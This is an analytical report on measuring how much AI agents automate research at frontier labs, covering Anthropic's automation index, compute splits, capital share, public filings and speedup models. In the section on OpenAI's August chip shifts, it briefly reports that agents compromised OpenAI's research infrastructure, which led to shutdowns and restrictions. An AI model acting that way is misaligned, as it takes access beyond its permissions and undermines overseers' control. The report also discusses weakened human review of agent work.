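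Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions is consistent with Claude leading more often. In May, Claude clearly completed 76% of the most open-ended tasks without needing corrections, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff have also corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. But a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate is not an independent check. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person.

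Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with about the same access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have. They could regrade a sample of the work. It is less certain how much they could publish, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also describes its figures as a snapshot and expects them to shift if labs agree to slow down. A lower figure next year could therefore reflect a change of policy rather than a decline in Claude's ability to lead research.

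### Compared with counting tokens

An agent might use a million tokens while a researcher directs it closely, or the same number after a single broad request. The work would probably get a 3 in the first case and a 4 in the second. The main advantage of grading who leads is that it distinguishes these cases, which a token count can't do. It also avoids some of the problems with OpenAI's usage figures, which can rise without the agents gaining more control over the work.

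Grading can also account for important work that takes few tokens, such as high-level planning. For this, an index has to weight work by something other than length, such as importance or the time a person would need, and each choice would give a different percentage.

Weighting also matters because minor extra work can inflate this measure, much as it inflates the share of code. Suppose a lab has 100 research tasks a month and AI leads 10 of them. Its staff then add 22 minor tasks that they would previously have skipped, and let AI lead them all. AI now leads 32 tasks out of 122, or 26%, although people lead the same 90 tasks as before. Grading a fixed list of tasks each month would solve this, but it would miss new kinds of research that agents make possible.

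Token counts show scale better than the index does. If Anthropic doubled its research and Claude still led 26% of it, Claude would be leading twice as much research, but the index would not change. The index could also stay the same if the number of agents grew tenfold from its level in August, when about 30,000 were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform alone.

The least reliable part of the grading is probably the distinction between levels 4 and 5, because it depends on whether people really supervise the work. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. If overloaded staff approve work after only a glance, that work is close to autonomous, but a judge that sees a person's approval may still grade it as level 4. The 0% at level 5 would then be too low. Anthropic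 could test for this by recording how long people spend reviewing work before they approve it and how often they send it back.

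## What does the way a lab divides its compute show?

Frontier labs rarely have as many chips as their researchers want, so running more agents usually means doing less of something else. A researcher at OpenAI can use tokens without worrying about the cost, but the company has to decide where its chips go. If it gives agents a growing share of its chips, its managers probably think the agents are worth more than the training runs or paying customers they displace. Token counts and grades of who led a task don't show how managers value the agents.

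Compute is also easier to check than most things inside a lab, because chips draw power and appear on bills. Wheatley quotes Anthropic describing it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. However, it is much easier to check how many chips a lab has than what it uses them for.

Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose use this kind of data: the distribution of compute and the capital share.

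### Internal inference and customers

The first metric is the share of a lab's compute, counted in arithmetic operations, that goes to each of seven uses: pretraining, mid-training (a later stage that usually uses more selective data), post-training (which includes reinforcement learning), evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. If compute shifts towards internal inference, agents may be doing more of the research. Comparing internal inference with the compute used to serve customers helps separate automation from ordinary growth, because a company that doubles in size may well double both.

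Suppose a lab uses 10 units of compute for internal inference and 40 for customers, a ratio of 0.25. If both double, to 20 and 80, the ratio stays the same. If staff then double the work they give agents, internal inference rises to 40 while customer use stays at 80, and the ratio rises to 0.5.

Changes in customer use can also move the ratio. If the original lab switches its free users to a smaller model, customer use might fall from 40 to 20, and the ratio would double even if the agents did nothing new. A hit product can lower the ratio while agents use more compute. If internal inference doubles to 20 and customer use triples to 120, the ratio falls to about 0.17. If agents become efficient enough to do the same work with half the compute, they will appear to be doing less.

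Labs also differ in which customers they count. Many people use a lab's models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales, while OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to its models. Whether such chips are counted may change the estimate of a lab's total compute by 10% to 25%. A lab that leaves them out will seem to use less compute for customers, so its ratio of internal to customer use will look higher than that of a lab that includes them.

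Internal inference also tends to look like a smaller share of a lab's compute when measured in arithmetic operations rather than chip-hours. A chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so it usually performs fewer operations per hour than it would in training.

Labs should be able to produce the figures, since they already track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. Chan and colleagues say the main difficulty is sorting the jobs. They suggest using one classifier to label jobs sent to the cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents. Publishing the results is harder, because competitors would learn how much compute a lab has and how productively it uses it. Many labs stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments,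 perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect the labs' secrets, but they could also hide one lab moving far ahead of the others.

### Capital share

The capital share looks at money instead of chips:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ all research and development costs

The reasoning is that if AI does work that people used to do, a lab should spend relatively more on compute and less on staff. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly feasible because companies already account for these costs separately and tax rules provide a standard definition of research and development. It is also less sensitive than the division of compute because it reveals little about a lab's methods.

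The drawback is that many other things affect it. Take an invented lab that spends $10 billion a year on research and development, of which $6 billion goes on compute. Here is what four different changes would do to its capital share:

| | Compute | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6bn | $3bn | $1bn | 60% |
| Chips cost 50% more to rent | $9bn | $3bn | $1bn | 69% |
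| The lab adds a $4bn training run | $10bn | $3bn | $1bn | 71% |
| Agents replace some staff | $8bn | $2.5bn | $1bn | 70% |
| Agents make staff more valuable, and pay rises | $8bn | $4.5bn | $1bn | 59% |

More expensive chips, a larger training run and real automation all move the share to about 70%. In the last case, the lab spends as much on agents as in the case before it, but the share falls slightly. That case is quite plausible, because Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before AI can do everything. If agents can write all the code but can't choose what to study, labs may compete harder for the few people who choose well.

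A lab could remove some of these effects by reporting its capital share at constant chip prices and excluding final training runs. Reporting the division of compute alongside the capital share would also help, since it would show whether the extra money went to training or inference. Neither step accounts for pay, so publishing headcount would be useful too.

The capital share also becomes less sensitive as it rises. If a lab that spends $8.5 billion of its $10 billion budget on compute doubles that spending and changes nothing else, its capital share rises only from 85% to 92%. The ratio of compute to other costs doubles, from 5.7 to 11.3, so the ratio is a better guide for labs that already spend most of their money on compute.

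Frontier labs may well be in that position, but the public figures are not enough to establish it. Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was roughly 70% of the $9.7 billion in total costs implied by its revenue and loss projections, but that bill includes the compute that served customers. Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

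### A baseline from before the agents

The best public baseline for how a lab divides its compute is an estimate for OpenAI in 2024. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and roughly $2 billion to running models for users. Final training runs of released models took only a minority of the research and development spending. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research, including work on unreleased models.

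The estimate has no separate line for internal inference. That probably matters little for 2024, since OpenAI's median researcher was still making only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. It would matter a great deal in a new version, because spending could shift substantially from experiments to agents without changing research's share of about 70%.

Epoch AI's later work mostly tracks labs' total compute. *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives OpenAI's reported cloud compute spending as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It also says most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

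### The compute behind each model

Final training runs get a lot of attention from outsiders, partly because they give each model a single number. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that labs should publish that number for all their models, which they could do right away because they already know it. The number would be useful, but it is a poor guide to how labs do their research.

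Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons for caution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more compute) has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

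For a lab of Anthropic's size, 10^26 operations is not much compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had the equivalent of more than a million H100s, a common Nvidia chip that can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A million H100s working at 40% of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 35 hours, or about three days with 16-bit arithmetic, which runs half as fast. Real training runs use fewer chips for longer, but 10^26 operations is still less than 1% of what a million H100s could do in a year.

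Anthropic must therefore have used the great majority of its compute for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments and agents. It could double the share that goes to agents without visibly changing the training compute of its next model. Faster progress at constant training compute would show that methods had improved, but either people or agents could have found the improvements.

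Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the rest of the statement because researchers need compute to find better methods. Experiment compute is therefore more relevant to research automation than the final run, but it is also hard to interpret. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Experiment compute and agent use would then rise together, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

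### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published its automation index and figures on its own compute. The compute figures cover one week, from 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research. Safety's share of AI-driven research and development alone was about 12%.

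The 12% is not AI's share of research compute. IT之家 gives no figure for that share, or for total compute, customer use, or the split between training, experiments and agents. Calculating Chan and colleagues' metric would require those figures.

The two percentages do put a rough ceiling on AI's share, though. Suppose AI-driven work took a share *a* of research compute, and safety took a share *s* of the compute for everything else. Then:

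0.06 = 0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)

Since *s* can't be less than zero, *a* can't be more than 0.5. If safety used 3% of the compute for other work, AI-driven work would have used a third of the total. Rounding in the published percentages could raise the maximum for *a* to about 0.57. The calculation assumes that Anthropic calculated both percentages from the same pool of research compute and defined safety the same way for each.

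A ceiling of about half can be consistent with AI doing at least large chunks of more than 90% of the research work, by Anthropic's count. A training run can use an enormous amount of compute whether a person or an agent set it up. And if Anthropic's "AI-driven" category covers only the agents' own inference, it leaves out the compute for any experiments they launched.

Anthropic considers its safety figures conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute for safety classifiers, which check for misuse. It also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. That could explain why safety's share is higher in AI-driven work, if that category leaves out most of the large training runs. The 12% is therefore weak evidence that safety research is more automated than other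 research.

One week is also a short time. If a large pretraining run had started the following Monday, every other share of compute might have shrunk even if nobody's priorities had changed. Larsen and Dean suggest that labs could report every two weeks, which would make such swings easier to recognise.

### How OpenAI's chips moved in August

OpenAI moved chips between uses that same summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

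OpenAI reports that in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other model classes rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

We can estimate from these percentages how the chips were divided. The other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra-class models, because a 17.2% rise in their chips replaced 85% of the chips lost in Astra's 59.2% fall. Out of every 100 chips in these workloads before the change, about 25 were working on Astra-class models and about 75 on other models. Afterwards, about 10 were working on Astra-class models and about 87 on other models, so the total fell by only two or three.

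Someone who saw only the Astra figure might have thought that OpenAI had cut its training research by more than half, while the other figure alone might have led them to think the research was growing quickly. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models that the restrictions did not cover, which also fits what the researchers reported.

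The share of compute that goes to internal inference could mislead in the same way. If a lab can't use some of its chips for training, it may give them to agents, and the agents' share of compute would rise even if nobody had found better work for the agents to do. The figures for all the other uses would reveal this if together they covered every chip the lab controls. OpenAI's figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, so the chips that did not move to other models may have gone to pretraining or customers, or sat idle.

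The name of a category can also mislead readers about the purpose of the work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to testing the new safety and security measures. In a breakdown by model, that compute would have looked as if it was being used to improve OpenAI's most advanced system.

### Categories that blur

Even a complete account depends on putting each job in the right category, and some jobs fit more than one. For example, a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning are computationally inference, but they are also part of training. Larsen and Dean count these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. Chan and colleagues have a separate category for post-training, where the attempts would fit more naturally.

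Internal inference, as Larsen and Dean define it, can grow a lot with no change in who does the research. Suppose a lab uses 20 units of compute on practice attempts and 5 on coding agents. If it doubles the compute for practice and leaves the agents' share at 5 units, internal inference grows by 80%, from 25 to 45 units.

Compute used to produce training data is harder to classify. An agent that designs a new kind of practice task and tests whether it works is doing what a researcher used to do, while a model that then writes a million variations on the task is closer to routine production. Both run inference to produce training data. If a lab counts all of this compute as agent work, a large batch of data will look like a jump in automation, but if it counts all of it as training, it will miss the work of the agent that designed the task.

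Compute used to serve customers can also contribute to training. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, 21% of compute serves customers, including 2 percentage points that produce text later used in training. They count those 2 points towards capabilities research, which raises its share of total compute from 64% to 66%. The example splits internal inference between capabilities research and other research, so a reader could not use it to calculate the ratio of internal to customer use.

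Larsen and Dean chose their categories for a different purpose, to help slow AI development by limiting the compute used to improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose detailed definitions for the same purpose. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both rules make sense for limiting compute, but the second is a bad fit for measuring automation, because an agent may need very little compute to decide which experiment a lab runs next.

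The logs behind such a disclosure could be more useful than the published shares. Larsen and Dean want the record of each research job to list the agent that started it, and the records of internal inference to list any research jobs that agents launched. A lab could then report how much of its experiment compute went to runs started by agents. This figure would include cases where an agent writes a few hundred tokens to start a week-long run on thousands of chips, even though those tokens add very little to internal inference. The lab would still have to find out whether the agent chose the experiment or only launched one that a researcher asked for.

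## What can outsiders infer from bills, filings and other public records?

Logs that link each experiment to the agent that started it exist only inside the labs. Outsiders have to work from records that labs and their suppliers produce for other reasons, such as renting chips, raising money or hiring. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties start by estimating the distribution of compute and the number of researchers. Epoch AI (2025) runs a public data hub that tracks the labs' revenue, funding, staff, usage and compute spending. The available records vary a good deal in speed and detail:

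| Record | What it measures | How often it appears | How late | Does it separate research from customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts | Capacity a lab has promised to pay for | When a lab or supplier discloses one | Often years before the use | No |
| Cloud spending | Money paid for chips | Irregularly, mostly in press reports | Months | Sometimes, roughly |
| Stock-market filings | Costs of compute, research and serving customers | Quarterly, once a company has listed in the US | One to four months | Partly, in dollars |
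| Data centres and power | Total capacity | Yearly figures from OpenAI, otherwise irregular | Weeks to months | No |
| Token totals | Text processed, mostly for customers | When a company chooses | Weeks | Rarely |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Quarterly, or through leaks | Weeks to months | Covers customers only |
| Headcount and job advertisements | Staff a lab has or wants | Continuously | Days to months | Roughly, by job title |
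| Leaks | Almost anything | Unpredictably | Days to a year | Occasionally |

### Cloud contracts and bills

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. The suppliers therefore have their own records of the labs' compute, and some of these become public.

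Contracts are poor evidence of current research, though they get the most attention. When Anthropic's draft stock-market prospectus leaked in October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed the company's commitments by supplier: $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Most of this money pays for future capacity, and Anthropic can decide later whether to use that capacity for training, agents or customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, but this is also poor evidence of current research because part of it goes to leases and power contracts for later use.

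A lab's contracts often become public because a supplier must disclose them to its investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traces some of Anthropic's deals through the filings of Amazon and the data centre company TeraWulf. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its Colossus data centre. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data company PitchBook, puts that capacity at more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts of power.

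An outsider who knew only the payment could have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of four. The price comes to at most $7.80 per chip-hour, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the cost of renting an H100 in early 2026 at around $2 an hour. At that price, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 860,000 of them. Some of the Colossus chips may be faster than an H100, and the payment may cover other things, so the two prices may not be directly comparable.

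Bills cover a past period, but they mostly measure what a lab reserved rather than what it used. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending regardless of how much its AI is used. A month of idle chips could therefore cost as much as one in which they ran thousands of agents.

Besides the total, the cloud provider can count chip-hours and measure how much data moves between chips and in and out of the data centre. It may also bill for raw chips separately from a service that sells customers access to the lab's models. From this, it could probably distinguish a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data, from a model answering requests. It would have much more trouble telling whose requests they were, because a researcher's agent and a customer's agent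 may run the same model on the same chips, and providers don't normally read what their clients process.

Each provider also sees only its own part of a lab's work. If Anthropic moved customer work from Amazon's chips to Google's and moved the same amount of research the other way, both providers would see a big change even though its overall split of compute between customers and research had stayed the same.

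Labs that run work in their own data centres leave no cloud bill for it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can all use their parent companies' chips, and Anthropic is building up dedicated capacity called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that much of the company's $895.4 billion in spending commitments relates to Anthropic Direct. Cloud bills may therefore become less useful as evidence about Anthropic too.

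### Anthropic's stock-market filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. In early September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) had found no audited figures, and the compute commitments in Anthropic's announcements came to just over $180 billion. The filing reported at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases alone. Anthropic may have signed some of these deals after early September, but anyone adding up its announcements probably missed much of the total.

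The most useful figures cover the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, up 135%, and says Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That can't be right if all of its compute cost $8.945 billion, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development expense, including staff.

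Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the cost of compute leaves about $6.5 billion for everything else, or 73% of the compute cost. The true figure could be higher, because the cost of serving customers may include non-compute costs such as support staff. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about $1.3 billion, or 56%.

Anthropic's spending on compute for other purposes therefore grew about fivefold in a year. Running many more agents for its own research could explain the increase, but so could larger training runs or more experiments. Serving more free users could also explain it, if Anthropic records that cost as marketing. The published figures don't break down the $6.5 billion any further.

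Public records allow a rough estimate of the capital share. If the whole $6.5 billion of compute spending went to research and development, and the $9.7 billion is the full research and development expense, compute made up about two-thirds of that expense. Outsiders could repeat this calculation every quarter to see a trend, but it would have all the weaknesses of the capital share, including its sensitivity to chip prices.

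Chip prices had a large effect in the next quarter. Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September. Revenue was 1.72 times that amount, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, which implies that compute spending rose 77% from about $5.6 billion. However, the third-quarter figure included $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Anthropic says in the filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

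Suppose short-term chips cost twice as much as chips under a long contract, and Anthropic had used none in the second quarter. The $5 billion would then have bought only as much compute as $2.5 billion under a long contract, and Anthropic's total compute would have risen by about a third instead of 77%. Price differences like this matter less over several years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) starts from $433 million in all of 2023, and finds that OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, at about threefold a year.

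The first-half figures came out almost four months after the period ended, and the third-quarter figures came out about five weeks after the quarter ended. If agent use doubles every month, as it recently did at OpenAI, it grows sixteenfold in four months. Leaks can come out sooner than a first filing. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), of Bloomberg, reported on Anthropic's second-quarter revenue from investor documents about six weeks after the quarter ended.

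OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 also became public through a leak. According to capefearadvisors, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. They list $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Leaks sometimes contain details that no company would publish, but outsiders can't rely on them to track a trend because they can't count on getting the same figure again the next quarter.

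A filing's wording can also be evidence of what a company intends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a reason to be careful, although it also wants them to buy its shares. Anthropic could have this plan even if very little of its research is automated.

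### The residual method

The $6.5 billion still combines training, experiments and internal inference. An analyst could try to estimate training and experiments separately and treat whatever remains as internal inference. This is the residual method:

internal inference = total compute − serving customers − training and experiments

Take an invented lab with 100 units of compute, give or take 10. Serving customers uses 45 units, give or take 10, and training and experiments use 40, give or take 8. That leaves 15 units for internal inference. If the three errors are independent, the error on the answer is the square root of the sum of their squares:

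√(10² + 10² + 8²) = √264 ≈ 16

The estimate is therefore 15, give or take 16, so the lab might be using nearly a third of its compute for agents or almost none.

The errors on the inputs were between 10% and 22%, which would be quite good for estimates from public data. But the error on the residual is more than 100%, because subtracting the inputs leaves a smaller number with a larger absolute error. To be reasonably confident that the residual of 15 units was more than zero, the analyst would need to estimate each input to within about 4 units.

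Real estimates are less precise than the invented ones in the example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of roughly a quarter either side. The 90% range for the total in the example is about a sixth either side.

Internal inference may also be well below 15% of the total. If 2,000 OpenAI researchers each used an average of $5,000 worth of tokens a day, about twice the October median, they would use $2.5 billion worth over 250 working days at API prices. That is 5% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The share would be smaller if running the agents costs OpenAI less than the API price. Agents could therefore take over much of the research without producing a residual that outsiders could detect.

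The method is more useful for tracking changes in internal inference than for estimating its level, if the errors stay the same. An analyst who always overestimates customer use by 10 units will still get the change right. But the errors will probably change when a lab switches to new chips or serves its customers with a smaller model. The residual also includes anything the analyst forgot to subtract, such as idle chips, evaluations or safety classifiers.

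### Power and token totals

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its compute capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its electrical capacity grew nearly tenfold, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt.

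Power is an even less reliable guide to the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. An outsider who assumed tokens grow in line with power or chips would have underestimated the growth.

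A large data centre's power use is hard to hide because the site needs a grid connection, building permits and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Outsiders can use this evidence to check a lab's claims about its total capacity, but not about how much of that capacity goes to research, since a building that draws 300 megawatts looks the same whether its chips are running experiments or serving customers.

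Published token totals are a more direct measure of what agents do, but companies usually announce them to show how popular their products are. Google has given monthly totals for all its products together, which would include the AI summaries in its search results. DeepMind's researchers could use agents many times more without visibly changing such a total. A figure for a lab's API alone would normally exclude usage by the lab's own staff, so it can't be used to measure how much they use agents either.

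Industry-wide figures, such as chip sales, are even less directly related to AI research automation. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

### Revenue, chip prices and staff

Todd prefers revenue to other measures of AI progress because he considers it the hardest to game, since customers are unlikely to pay more and more for agents that don't help them. The frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

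Rapid revenue growth makes it more plausible that the same models are useful inside the labs, but it doesn't measure internal use, because a lab's own staff don't pay for tokens. When chips are scarce, revenue and internal use could even move in opposite directions, since a lab that gives more chips to its researchers has fewer to serve customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. This is little evidence about its research in either direction, partly because price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

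Todd also suggests watching the price of renting chips. If a chip can run agents whose work is worth far more than the rent, companies should bid up the price. Prices had been falling by around 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute suggests chips were still scarce in the third quarter. Price data is available almost immediately, but it covers the whole market, so a surge in customer demand would raise prices just as a surge in automated research would.

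Even headcounts are uncertain. Since the end of 2023, market research firms' estimates of OpenAI's headcount have been about twice those in press reports. Based on the press figures, OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. Together with You's growth rates for compute spending, these figures imply that compute spending per employee has been rising by roughly three-quarters a year at OpenAI and a third at Anthropic.

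If agents were simply replacing people, we might expect the ratio at Anthropic to rise faster than that. But total headcount includes sales and support staff, and a company needs more of them as it gains customers. Counting only researchers would be better, although labs often give engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff". We also have no reason to expect automation to reduce hiring at first. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic lists hiring and retaining staff among the possible uses of the money from its share sale.

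Job advertisements appear as soon as a lab starts looking, so they may change before headcount does. A shift from seeking junior programmers to seeking people who can direct large numbers of agents would suggest that the lab is automating more of its research. However, one advertisement may lead to twenty hires or none, and labs also recruit privately.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

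OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more than most labs about how their researchers use agents. For their American competitors, the best outside figures are Epoch AI's estimates of total compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
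| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips and use them for many things. Google's chips also run its other AI products and serve cloud customers, including Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes accounts every quarter, but Todd finds it hard to separate even Gemini's revenue from the rest of Google's. The compute that DeepMind's agents use is even harder to separate out.

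The estimate for xAI is much more precise, partly because Epoch AI knows a lot about the Colossus data centres. But the number of chips at Colossus is becoming a worse guide to xAI's research because SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX has been a public company since June, and its AI business drove its first profit after listing, but income from renting chips to other labs isn't evidence that xAI is automating its own research.

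Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published accounts detailed enough for Epoch AI to separate spending on research compute, other compute and staff. The data is old, however. Both companies released their filings in January 2026, and according to awesomecapital (2026), a blog that reposted Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax's covered only the first three quarters of 2025 and Z.ai's only the first half. The research compute figures also combine training, experiments and any agents the researchers use.

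For Chinese labs that belong to larger companies, such as Alibaba's, outsiders would have to guess how much of the parent's compute the lab gets, as they would for Google DeepMind. Privately owned labs don't have to publish accounts for investors. If one handed most of its research to agents, outsiders would probably learn of it from its own announcements, a leak or an unexpectedly good model.

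## How much faster does research go when agents do more of it?

Even with a complete record of how much a lab's agents ran, estimating how much they sped up AI progress takes two conversions. The first is from the agents' running time to human labour, and the second is from labour to research progress, which also requires chips. Under different reasonable assumptions, the same usage figure can imply that progress became about 15% faster or twice as fast.

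### From agent hours to labour

In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Let *q* be the value of an agent hour in human hours. If the two kinds of labour simply add, a lab's labour compared with having no agents is:

*L* = 1 + 3.1*q*

*L* is 4.1 if an agent hour is worth a full human hour (*q* = 1) and 1.31 if it is worth a tenth of one (*q* = 0.1). The usage data doesn't measure *q*. It could be above 1, because agents read and type much faster than people, or close to zero, because running time includes dead ends and duplicate attempts.

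One way around this is to estimate labour from what people and agents produce together. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor's output was estimated to need more than 24 hours of work. Long working days can't explain that, although a change merged on one day may include work from earlier days. The method also estimates how long the code would take to write, which may have little to do with how much it was needed.

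The formula assumes that researchers spend no time directing or checking agents. If this takes a third of their day, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.67. At *q* = 0.1, total labour is then 0.98, slightly less than with no agents. At *q* = 1 it is still 3.77, so supervision time matters most when agents are not very good.

Adding agent hours to human hours also treats agents like extra staff. Redwood Research calls this a "parallel" gain and considers it much less useful than a "serial" one, in which the existing staff do everything faster. Four people usually can't finish a project in a quarter of the time one person would take, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Most of OpenAI's agent-workdays come from several agents running at once, so 4.1 times the labour is probably worth less than every researcher working 4.1 times as fast.

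### From labour to research output

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights on labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*K*), it gives:

research output = *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.5

Labour and experiment compute are both measured relative to what the lab would otherwise have had. Doubling both doubles the output, while doubling only one raises it by 41%. If experiment compute stays the same, 4.1 times the labour gives about 2.0 times the output, and 1.31 times the labour gives 1.14 times the output.

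In this model, labour can make up for missing compute without limit, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output. A more general model has an elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can stand in for the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, the inputs substitute poorly, and with equal weights the formula becomes:

research output = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

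With compute fixed at 1, the output can never reach 2, however large *L* becomes. Here is what the two models give for OpenAI's August figure:

| Value of an agent hour (*q*) | Labour | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.02 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 3.21 | 1.82 |

When agents add little labour, the models give nearly the same speedup, so the main uncertainty is the value of an agent hour. The choice of model matters much more once agents multiply labour several times.

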